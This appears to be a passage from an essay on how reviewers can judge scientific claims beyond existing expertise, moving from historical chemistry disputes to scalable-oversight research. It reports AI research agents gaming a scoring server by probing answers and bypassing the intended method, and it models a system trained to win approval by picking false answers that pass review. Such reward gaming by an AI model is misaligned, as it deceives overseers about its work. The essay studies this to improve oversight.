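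No one needed a theory of bonding in NaCl3 to measure its repeating block, just as no one needed to know where the atoms were in a quasicrystal. But the measurement did rely on the prediction, because the sample was a speck containing several substances, and the researchers recognised the new ones by calculating which diffraction spots to expect. The prediction could still have failed this test, since a single wrong dimension would have put the expected spots in the wrong places.

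This is the closest historical parallel to a machine's claim about unfamiliar chemistry, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The team included specialists in high-pressure experiments, and it made only the two easiest of its five new compositions. Searches of this kind also produce predictions that stay unconfirmed for years. In 2009 Oganov and others predicted that lithium would combine with two, six or eight hydrogen atoms under pressure, but according to the 2013 paper, experiments had so far failed to find these compounds. At that point a chemist could not have said whether the prediction was wrong or the experiments had not reached the right conditions.

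### Polywater

In 1961 the Soviet physicist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water condensed in hair-thin quartz tubes behaved strangely. Boris Derjaguin, who ran a surface physics laboratory in Moscow, continued the work and reported a syrupy liquid that froze at about −40 °C and boiled at 150 °C or above. Western scientists paid attention only after Derjaguin described it at a meeting in England in 1966. The American chemist Robert Stromberg later told Slate (2013) that many treated it almost as a joke. Then a British researcher repeated some of the experiments, and Stromberg found the liquid easy to make.

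In June 1969 Stromberg, Warren Grant and Ellis Lippincott, an expert in spectroscopy, published measurements of the infrared light that the liquid absorbed. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, the paper persuaded doubters because the pattern matched no known substance and Lippincott had built one of the two best instruments in the country. Physics Today reported that year that the researchers had looked for contamination and found no oils, greases or silica gel and only traces of sodium. They concluded that the water molecules had linked into chains, hence the name polywater.

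As with the predicted crystals, failing to find a match did not show that the substance was new, because the record might lack the right mixture. According to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, the chemist Pethica had confirmed some of Derjaguin's results two months before the paper appeared, but warned that nobody could rule out an impure solution until someone made polywater in larger amounts. Even in late 1970, the world's supply would barely have filled a vodka glass.

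Another objection was that polywater, which was said to boil at a higher temperature than water, should be the more stable form, so the oceans ought to have turned into it long ago. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked that if polywater existed, so would an animal that drank water, excreted polywater and lived on the energy released. This objection needs no special knowledge of polywater and reaches the correct conclusion, but it is incomplete, because a more stable form may not appear if the change is very slow. Diamond, for example, does not turn into graphite at room temperature.

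Work at Bell Labs in the United States revealed the artefact. In March 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto reported that their polywater consisted largely of sodium and chlorine. Rousseau then analysed his own sweat after a game of handball and found nearly the same infrared pattern, a match that Lippincott's group had lacked. In Time's *Doubts about Polywater*, Robert Davis, a chemist who worked with Rousseau, explained that even a careful chemist could miss the contamination, because salts from skin and breath hang in the air around everyone and the glass can absorb them.

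Derjaguin conceded that the first samples might have been impure but insisted that purified polywater kept its properties. Disputes like this are hard to end because each side can blame the other's technique, which sociologists of science call the experimenter's regress. An experiment that removed the suspected cause helped end this one. *The spectra of polywater* (Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing, 1971) reported that no polywater formed when the apparatus had been thoroughly steamed. Other laboratories that cleaned their glassware also failed to make it. In *Nature of "Anomalous Water"* (Derjaguin and Churaev, 1973), Derjaguin attributed the effect to impurities, seven years after the talk in England. Chemists could settle the matter without understanding linked water molecules, but they had to recognize the infrared spectrum of sweat, and few would have thought to check for it.

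### LK-99

In July 2023 a team in South Korea announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields. The claim broke mainly with precedent, since no accepted law forbids superconductivity at room temperature. Earlier records, such as 203 kelvin (−70 °C) in a compound of hydrogen and sulphur, had required high pressure. The team cited a sudden fall in electrical resistance and magnetic effects above room temperature, and proposed that copper atoms had replaced some of the lead and slightly shrunk the crystal.

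Laboratories elsewhere quickly tried the published recipe and got conflicting results. *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (2023) cites one report of superconductivity, but only below 110 kelvin, and another of a sample that levitated over a magnet. The samples made for the paper itself showed no superconductivity. The paper also suggests that earlier attempts may have failed because the copper must occupy particular positions, so a believer could still have argued that no one had made the right material.

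The samples contained copper sulphide as an impurity, and physicists already knew that this compound changes structure at about 104 °C. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O containing Cu2S* (2023), posted within weeks of the claim, measured pure copper sulphide and a mixture of it with LK-99. Both showed a sharp fall in resistance like the one in the original announcement, but neither reached zero resistance. Another August paper, *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023), surveyed earlier attempts and found that none had reproduced the claimed superconductivity.

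*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (November 2023) is the most complete test of the claim that LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor. Samples made by the original recipe showed the reported electrical and magnetic anomalies. A sample without copper sulphide showed none of them and was an insulator, with a resistivity above 10^11 ohm-centimetres. Pure copper sulphide also showed the anomalies. The experiment required knowledge of how copper sulphide behaves, but no theory of room-temperature superconductivity.

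Other laboratories easily reproduced the strange effects reported for polywater and LK-99 by following the same procedures. This was poor evidence for the proposed explanations, because the procedures also reproduced the impurities that caused the effects. The LK-99 claim took months to settle, compared with years for polywater, partly because chemists could make LK-99 in lumps large enough to analyse and compare.

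### Why these cases give no rate of error

The people who settled the four disputes needed to know which ordinary things could imitate the new substance, such as twinned crystals, sweat or copper sulphide, but they did not need to understand the substance itself. A reviewer may therefore be able to test a claim outside existing expertise by asking what familiar effect could produce the same evidence. This works only if the reviewer thinks of the right effect. Lippincott's group tested for several contaminants but missed the one responsible for their results.

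Two true claims and two false ones can't show how often claims that break the rules are true, because historians tend to remember the ones that overturned a textbook or fooled many people. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 such claims are true, and that historians record half of the true ones but only one in a hundred of the false ones. Their books would contain ten true claims and about ten false ones, and a reader might think that half of all such claims were true when only one in fifty was. Nobody knows the real figures, because claims that experts rejected at once leave few records, and no one may ever have learned whether some of them were true.

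The cases are also remembered because someone could settle them. All four concerned a substance that a laboratory could make and measure with existing instruments, so they cannot show what happens when no such test exists. They also leave out observations that no one pursued. In 1981, a year before Shechtman's discovery, the crystallographer Alan Mackay warned that a non-repeating pattern "might go unrecognized if unexpected". Another microscopist could have seen ten spots and attributed them to twinning.

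Hindsight also affects how people describe the scientists involved. In *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992), Rousseau blamed the polywater episode on a loss of objectivity. Yet Derjaguin and Shechtman both held to a claim after colleagues had offered an ordinary explanation, and a referee who knew only that much could not have distinguished the two cases. Their evidence differed because only Shechtman had already ruled out the obvious alternative.

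Quasicrystals, polywater and LK-99 all received unusual attention. Cahn counted about 10,000 papers on quasicrystals by 2001, and many laboratories worked at once on polywater and, decades later, on LK-99. A single strange entry among GNoME's 381,000 predicted stable crystals is unlikely to attract that much effort, so it could remain unsettled even if the experiment needed to test it were simple.

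## Arguments about judging what one does not know

When nobody runs the experiment that would settle a claim, people must take someone's word for it or go without an answer. Philosophers have developed accounts of when it is reasonable to believe what one cannot check, usually with patients and doctors or jurors and witnesses in mind. These accounts assume that an expert exists, so they help show what a reviewer loses when there is none.

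### Knowledge that no single person holds

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies and could not assess them. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that their belief is still rational, because they have good reasons to think that someone else has done the research. An appeal to authority can pass through several people, as when a patient asks one doctor which cardiologist to trust, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence.

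Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. Five groups in different places then searched more than two million pictures for the 47 events that the result was based on. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was calculated. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. According to Hardwig, either a person in such a case can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no member does.

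On either description, somebody has to understand each step. In Hardwig's scheme, one person knows a fact, a second trusts the first and knows what the fact implies, and a third combines that conclusion with another colleague's result. In the earlier example of dust, bacteria and rainfall, nobody understands how the links combine, so the group does not know the claim either.

Accepting a claim about a wholly new phenomenon is harder to justify, because the chain of trust ends with the AI system. Hardwig defined an expert as someone who has inquired in a sustained and systematic way, whether or not their views are true. An AI system that has run thousands of calculations might qualify. However, laypeople mostly find out who has inquired properly by asking other experts, and Hardwig conceded that someone who cannot find out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to anyone.

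### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Hardwig called the layperson's trust in experts blind, but Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that it need not be. A novice who must choose between two experts who disagree may have five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence, signs of bias, and their track records. Some of these are much more useful than others when there is no human expert at all.

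Novices can seldom judge an expert's arguments directly, because only a specialist can assess most of the statements in them. They can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman counts as inconclusive evidence that the first has greater expertise. A reviewer could compare two AI systems in the same way by watching them argue. But the reviewer would be inferring knowledge from skill in argument, and the system that argues better may not know more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who are not also skilled debaters.

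A second person's agreement counts as evidence only if that person might have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's opinion. Goldman shows that the same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Agreement among ten copies of one AI model is likely to add almost nothing, since the copies share their training and so probably many of their mistakes. Agreement among models from different companies is better evidence, though they learn from much of the same text.

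*Appraisals* of competence, such as degrees, are unavailable, because a degree means that established specialists have found the holder competent, and here there are no specialists. Evidence of *bias* is still available, but it mostly gives reasons for doubt. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. If developers have trained a system to win approval, a reviewer has a similar reason for caution, but a system that gives no such reason may still be incompetent.

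*Track records*, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence, are also the most useful evidence when no expert can judge a claim. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Somebody who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack. A machine can build up a record in the same way. For example, the calculations behind NaCl3 had already reproduced how ordinary salt shrinks under pressure. The method fails for claims that never become checkable, and a record in one area may be weak evidence of reliability in another.

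Levy objects to the whole list. He argues that people use these criteria only to extend existing trust to new sources. For example, to judge whether scientists agree for good reasons, an outsider must know how much they ought to rely on one another, which varies by field and takes expertise to judge. This objection seems not to apply to an eclipse, which anybody can see, but few scientific results are so visible. A novice checking a machine's record usually has to trust the laboratories that reported the outcomes.

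### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Goldman reached his conclusion about followers by comparing how likely their agreement is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The same comparison gives a simple model of a reviewer. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let *h* be the probability that the reviewer approves a true claim, and *f* the probability that the reviewer approves a false one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

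odds of truth after approval = odds of truth before × (*h* / *f*).

Suppose that 5% of a machine's claims are true, and that a reviewer approves 90% of true claims (*h* = 0.9) and 10% of false ones (*f* = 0.1). Of 1,000 claims, the reviewer would approve 45 of the 50 true ones and 95 of the 950 false ones. An approved claim would therefore have only a 32% chance of being true, even though the reviewer judges nine claims in ten correctly. To raise that chance to 95% while still approving 90% of true claims, the reviewer could approve only one false claim in 400. Approval by a second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would raise it from 32% to 81%, but approval by one who merely follows the first would leave it at 32%.

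If the reviewer cannot tell true claims from false ones, they approve both at the same rate, so *h* equals *f* and the ratio is one. A claim with a 5% chance of being true still has a 5% chance after approval. Being stricter does not help, because approving one claim in ten at random is as uninformative as approving nine in ten.

Oversight researchers use a closely related quantity. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) have an AI system argue for the true answer to a question and, separately, for the false one. If the judge assigns probability 0.8 to the true answer in the first case and 0.6 to the false answer in the second, the method scores log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, which is the logarithm of the ratio 0.8/0.6 (about 1.33).

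They prefer this score to the judge's accuracy because accuracy can be high with no oversight at all. On a sample of school mathematics problems, a 2024 model chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever the system said would have been right just as often. That judge would have accepted wrong answers just as readily, so *h* and *f* in the model above are both 1.

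### Training a system to win approval

The calculation so far assumes that false claims do not adapt to the reviewer, but developers often train AI systems on human ratings. Suppose that each question has one true answer and many false ones, and that the reviewer would approve 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones. Suppose also that the system has learned to predict the reviewer's verdicts. When it misses the true answer, it drafts several false ones and submits one that will pass, if there is one. If the drafts pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 22 drafts it is just over 90%, about the same as for a true answer, so approval is almost no evidence either way. With 30 it is about 96%, so the ratio falls to 0.94 and approval becomes slight evidence against a claim.

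If a reviewer approves true claims with probability *h* and false claims with probability *f*, approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *h*/*f*. This ratio can never fall below *h*, because *f* cannot exceed 1. Approval is therefore badly misleading only when the reviewer also rejects many true claims, which is most likely in unfamiliar areas. For example, someone who knew only the textbook rules of chemistry would have rejected the true claim that NaCl3 can exist and accepted a false claim that followed those rules. If *h* is 0.3 and *f* is close to 1, approval lowers a claim's chance of being true from 5% to less than 2%.

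Training on approval also has benefits that this example leaves out. It can make the system right more often, which raises the probability that a claim is true before anyone reviews it, and it can produce clearer explanations of true claims, which raises *h*. Both benefits depend on reviewers who can usually recognise a right answer, because otherwise their ratings don't steer the training towards true claims.

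Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, apply this reasoning to plans for AI agents to do the research that would keep later AI systems safe. They expect the errors that remain after review to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent is sabotaging the work. They also expect "alien mistakes", which do not resemble human ones. For example, an agent testing whether a model schemes against its developers might name the test file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might not think to look for it. The argument mainly concerns future systems, and they acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch.

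### Sandwiching and its missing layer

Scalable oversight methods try to help a reviewer judge claims better than they could alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a method in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a person judges the debate, and developers reward the systems according to the verdict. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a false claim after the opposing system has pointed it out.

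To test such a method, researchers have to compare the judges' verdicts with the right answers. They can get those answers by *sandwiching*, which places the AI system between non-specialists and specialists. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposes tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. The non-specialists use the method under test to supervise the system without the specialists' help, and the specialists then score the results. For example, people with no training in chemistry could use an AI system to judge GNoME's crystals, and Cheetham and Seshadri could mark their answers.

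No specialist can judge a claim that lies outside existing expertise. As juan v explains in a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers cannot study oversight directly on the tasks they care about, because they would not know whether anyone had succeeded. They can only show that a method works on questions that somebody can answer and hope that it carries over. It might not, because a debater who could cite published evidence against a false claim on a known question may have none to cite on an unknown one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods which do well in their tests may work only where ground truth exists.

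The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests a version that comes closer to real ignorance. Developers would keep recent results in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, out of a system's training data. Physicists who do not know string theory would then try to reproduce the results with the system's help. Neither the physicists nor the system would have seen the results, but string theorists would still have had to find them first. Carlsmith thinks this kind of help probably has limits. A large team of ordinary crowd workers probably could not judge new string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI debates about it, and string theorists might be equally unable to judge superhuman string theory.

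### The bet behind easy-to-hard generalisation

Developers could also stop trying to judge the hard cases and train a system only on questions whose answers they are sure of, on the assumption that it will stay accurate on the rest. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes this approach as a way to stop models from exploiting the weaknesses of human ratings. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes it from methods that improve human oversight, because it is meant for hard tasks on which human supervision may not be available. The trained system could also judge scientific claims.

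Early experiments were encouraging. In *Generalization Analogies*, a language model trained on easy visual pattern puzzles scored 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would have scored 50%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training models on easy questions gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that came from training them on the hard questions themselves, although the benefit might shrink once the gap in difficulty became large enough. The researchers could measure this only on questions that people had already labelled reliably, and they could not rule out that the models had seen some of the answers before.

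Carlsmith proposes extending such evidence step by step. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a system on level one and test it on level two. Success on level two is some evidence that training will also carry over to level three. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the step from two to three resembles the step from one to two, which no test on levels one and two can establish.

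Unfamiliar claims differ from known cases in more than difficulty. Before NaCl3 was discovered, for example, experiments on salt had seemed to confirm that sodium and chlorine combine only one to one, even at very high pressure. A judge trained on those results would have been wrong about NaCl3 despite being right about every case that anyone could check. More tests of the same kind would only have made people trust the judge more.

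The calculations that predicted NaCl3 had also passed tests on ordinary salt, and they were right about the new compound. They computed energies and volumes instead of extending a pattern of familiar formulas, and the physics they relied on still held at high pressure. It therefore helps to know what a judge bases its verdicts on, and Carlsmith hopes that researchers will learn to see this in AI systems by studying their inner workings. Until they do, the developers of an AI judge must predict performance that they cannot measure, a problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

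### Anthropic's automated researchers

An experiment from April 2026 shows what AI research agents can do when someone already has the correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports work on *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a small AI model teaches a larger one. The small model stands in for people, and the large one for a future system that knows more than they do. The score is 0 if the large model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

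Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for teaching the larger model which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each could propose ideas, run experiments, read the others' findings and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, neither of which the agents had worked on. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

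Some of the agents' methods improved the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and told the larger model to choose the most common answer, which was usually right. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that none of them had predicted these tricks. They were able to catch and disqualify such entries because people could still read the code and see what was wrong with it.

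The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and it produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, whereas Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect they set it up poorly, and a single attempt is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail at scale. But the result shows that a high score on a measurable target can depend on the particular models and data, even when nobody has cheated.

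Anthropic warned that as such systems improve, their ideas could become much harder to verify and produce an "alien science". Wen and colleagues called a few of the agents' ideas alien but could still understand all of them, and checking the ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward only results, and suggest also training the agents to be understandable.

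In a follow-up that put part of this into practice, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner required each agent to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing any results. A second AI system rejected methods whose code did not match the paper. The agents worked on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and excessive agreement with users. On the seven faults for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones, though the researchers had no chance to refine theirs. A companion paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The methods in these experiments were tested on a benchmark, so nobody had to judge a claim on its merits.

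### Carlsmith's case for empirical science

Carlsmith thinks people are good at evaluating work that aims to improve a number, and reasonably good at evaluating sciences such as physics and biology, where experts have often reached agreement. He credits this to experiments, which keep correcting hypotheses, and to mathematical arguments, which can be checked. Where neither is available, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to last.

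This classification sorts results by how people can check them, however original the thinking behind them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it with the empirical sciences because it made predictions that others could test. By the same standard, a strange compound that a laboratory can make counts as ordinary science even if no chemist understands it. Quasicrystals fit this account well.

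The record Carlsmith relies on comes from research by people, whose colleagues usually had some reason to think they were trying to get things right. He accepts that such evidence is harder to get about AI systems, so reviewers may have to examine the work itself more closely. Bowkis and colleagues agree that physics corrects its mistakes because its hypotheses are easy to test. They are less confident about research where each experiment is easy to check but its meaning is a matter of judgment. The polywater dispute was partly like this, since the measurements were repeatable but scientists disagreed about what they showed.

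## Reviewers who each know one part

A claim that combines several fields has an expert for each part, unlike a claim about a wholly new phenomenon. Funding agencies have sent proposals that combine fields to panels of specialists for decades, so there are records of how the panels scored them. These records cover only proposed research, and they seldom show whether the scores were right.

### Funding for proposals that cross fields

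Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme suits the question because a single annual competition covers every discipline, and because the council supplied data on rejected as well as funded proposals.

Every applicant chooses from 1,238 codes for fields of research and gives each chosen code a percentage. The codes form a tree, in which the study of evolutionary family trees, for example, is a branch of evolutionary biology, which is a branch of the biological sciences. Bromham and colleagues scored proposals on this tree with a measure that ecologists use to compare the diversity of species in different places. A proposal scores 0 if it stays in one field and 1 if it divides itself evenly between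 fields that are as far apart as possible. A project that joins biology and art therefore scores higher than one that joins biochemistry and genetics.

If *p* is the probability of funding and *d* is this score, the line that best fitted the data was

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.355 − 0.403*d*.

This gives a proposal in a single field a 20.5% chance of funding and one with the widest possible spread across fields a 14.7% chance, which is more than a quarter lower.

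Nearly all fields had lower success rates in mixed proposals. If a mixed proposal merely averaged the success rates of its fields, weak fields would have gained from being mixed with strong ones. Large teams were not the problem either, since proposals with more investigators did slightly better. Accounting for the applicant's university hardly changed the slope.

Bromham and colleagues list other possible causes that their data cannot separate. Reviewers may be unable to judge every part of a mixed proposal, or applicants may find an unusual combination harder to explain. The proposals may also be worse on average, since people from different fields need time to develop a shared language. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, adds that specialists may be ill-equipped to evaluate a proposal's plan for combining its parts, even if they can judge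 the parts.

### Scores from evaluators near and far

The Australian data do not show how much each reviewer knew. To measure the effect of knowledge, a study needs evaluators close to a topic and evaluators far from it to judge the same proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran such a study for *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, at an American medical school that had invited short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system.

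The school received 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from its faculty, in roughly equal numbers from three groups: people who had published on these diseases, people who hadn't but had co-written papers with someone who had, and people with no connection to the subject. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them. This produced 2,130 scores.

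A librarian tagged each proposal with the standard subject headings of the medical literature. The researchers compared these with the headings on each evaluator's papers and ranked the evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its heading pairs that had never appeared together on any paper in PubMed, a large database of life science research.

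Evaluators who had not published on these diseases scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average. The most distant evaluators gave scores about one point higher than the closest ones. Because the assignment was random, distance must have caused the difference, and the researchers suggest that people close to a subject notice more of a proposal's flaws. When they ranked the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores alone, a proposal moved about 32 places on average. Some of that movement is presumably noise, because the ranking used fewer scores.

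Highly novel proposals also scored lower. A straight-line fit put the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for the drop. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on distance because nobody can assign novelty at random. It also uses only 689 of the scores, those for proposals whose authors worked at the same university and had publication records the researchers could take into account.

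Evaluators further from the subject gave higher scores, but they disagreed with one another no more than closer evaluators did. Scores were also no more spread out when the proposals were more novel. An editor looking at the distant evaluators' scores would have had no sign that they knew less. All the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers, so the distances were small compared with the gap between, say, a mineralogist and a cloud physicist.

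### Evidence from other panels

Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, a study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health. Li found that proposals citing committee members' work were more likely to win a grant, whereas the medical school's evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. The committees' decisions on those proposals also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely, which suggests that familiarity brought useful knowledge as well as favour. Unlike the medical school's evaluators, the committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together.

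A Dutch experiment raises doubts about how much reviewers' knowledge of the science affects their rankings. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) describes a competition for early-career awards of €800,000. A random half of the panellists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text had no detectable effect on the rankings. A paragraph may be enough to convey a good idea, but the panellists may also have judged the applicant more than the plan. Reviewers could not judge an AI system that way if it had no record in the field.

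Neither the Australian study nor the medical school experiment tested whether closer experts make better predictions. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, an experiment registered by a researcher at the Polytechnic University of Milan, was designed to test this. It matches reviewers to proposals at random and compares how well those with closer and more distant expertise predict a proposal's social value. According to its registration, it was to run in the winter of 2025–26.

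### What a low score leaves open

In the Australian figures, the lower funding rate for the most mixed proposals could reflect weaker proposals or worse reviewing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that panels fund 40% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones within a single field. The funding rate of 20.5% then implies that 35% of those proposals are sound. The 14.7% rate for the most mixed proposals could mean that panels judged them just as well but only 16% were sound. It could also mean that 35% were sound but panels recognised fewer of them, funding 23% of the sound ones, and still funded 10% of the unsound ones. The funding records would look the same in both cases, but the reviewers would be at fault only in the second.

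A single rejection is even less informative, because panels reject most proposals of either kind. By the fitted line, they turn down about 80% of proposals in a single field and 85% of those that mix fields the most.

Scores of this kind also don't measure whether a claim is true. The evaluators at the medical school judged the likely impact on patients, care or research, and a correct hypothesis can have little impact. Boudreau and colleagues think evaluators misjudge very novel ideas by applying knowledge from familiar cases, but they never observed the proposals' true quality and accept that novel ideas may turn out worse on average. If a panel gave a low score to an AI system's strange proposal, it would be similarly unclear whether the panel had misjudged the proposal or the proposal was weak.

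### Whether AI reviewers fill the gaps

AI models have learned from text in every field, so they might supply knowledge that a panel lacks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which 45 scientists rated criticisms from human and AI reviewers, gives some evidence. The 82 papers reviewed came from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had published the human reviewers' reports. The AI reviews came from three models available in December 2025. For each paper, a model could read the manuscript, supplementary files and any code, and make up to five criticisms. Scientists from each paper's subfield rated every criticism.

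| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were also significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were useful. The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI reviewers, because human reviewers made about nine each, including minor ones.

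Of the scientists' 132 written comments on the AI reviewers' strengths, 45 praised their attention to statistics and method, and 28 praised them for inspecting the code, which one scientist admitted not having time to do regularly. Of the 260 comments on weaknesses, the largest group, 54, concerned ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to repeat the analysis. The physicist who rated the criticism replied that the collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep those details internal and nobody expects them to be published.

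The AI reviewers were therefore most useful for checks that apply in any field, and less reliable on field-specific knowledge, which a panel lacks when none of its members works in the field. This pattern did not always hold, since 27 comments praised the AI reviewers' technical depth in a particular subject.

Adding several AI reviewers to a panel helps less than adding one. Only 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's report on the same paper. When the study compared criticisms in pairs, two AI reviewers had made the same point in 21% of pairs and two humans in 3%. The researchers also simulated different panels for 53 papers and counted the fully useful criticisms that only one panel member had made. Three humans produced 3.9 of these per paper, as did two humans and one AI reviewer. Three AI reviewers produced 1.8. All three models had the same instructions to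 put the most important criticisms first, which may explain some of the overlap.

About one in six AI criticisms was wrong or unclear, and a specialist had to identify them. Specialists agreed on whether a criticism was correct only 86% of the time, and on how significant it was only 60% of the time. Without a specialist, an editor would get good and bad criticisms mixed together, including those based on a misunderstanding of the field. Newer models are stronger, but the study cannot show how well they would do on a subject that none of its raters knew.

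### Accuracy from rejected answers

Someone who cannot say which answer is right may still be able to rule one out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be confident that it is not heart disease. Researchers call this a *complementary label*. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from complementary labels alone.

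Suppose every question has *K* possible answers, one of them right, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. For each question, the researchers choose one specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is theirs. If the specialist says yes, the right answer is known, which gives a *full label*. If the specialist says no, their answer is wrong, and the researchers check whether the AI system chose it.

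Let *A* be the system's accuracy, and let *q* be the share of questions on which it avoids the rejected answer. There are two cases:

- If the system is right, which happens with probability *A*, it always avoids the rejected answer, because the rejected answer is wrong.
- If the system is wrong, with probability 1 − *A*, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers. The specialist was chosen at random, so each wrong answer is equally likely to be the rejected one. The system avoids it with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1).

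Adding the two cases gives

*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1) = (*A* + *K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four possible answers and *q* = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Out of 1,000 questions, a system with 70% accuracy gets 300 wrong, and it gives the rejected answer on about 100 of those. It therefore avoids the rejected answer on about 900 questions. Without the correction, 90% would greatly overstate the system's accuracy, since even a system that got every question wrong would avoid the rejected answer two-thirds of the time.

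The estimate is less precise than one from full labels because complementary labels catch only a third of the system's mistakes, and multiplying *q* by three also triples its random error. With *n* full labels, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its random error, is *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*, or 0.21/*n* here. With *n* complementary labels it is (*K* − 1)²*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, or 0.81/*n*. This is about 3.9 times as large, so it takes about 390 complementary labels to match 100 full ones. In general, the number needed to replace one full label is 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*, which rises quickly when there are many possible answers or the system is often wrong.

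### Tests on medical and financial questions

Yin and colleagues ran their experiments on questions with known answers and generated the "not my field" statements from the answer key, without consulting any specialists. The tests therefore show that the statistics work if specialists answer correctly. Like sandwiching, the tests need questions that somebody can already answer.

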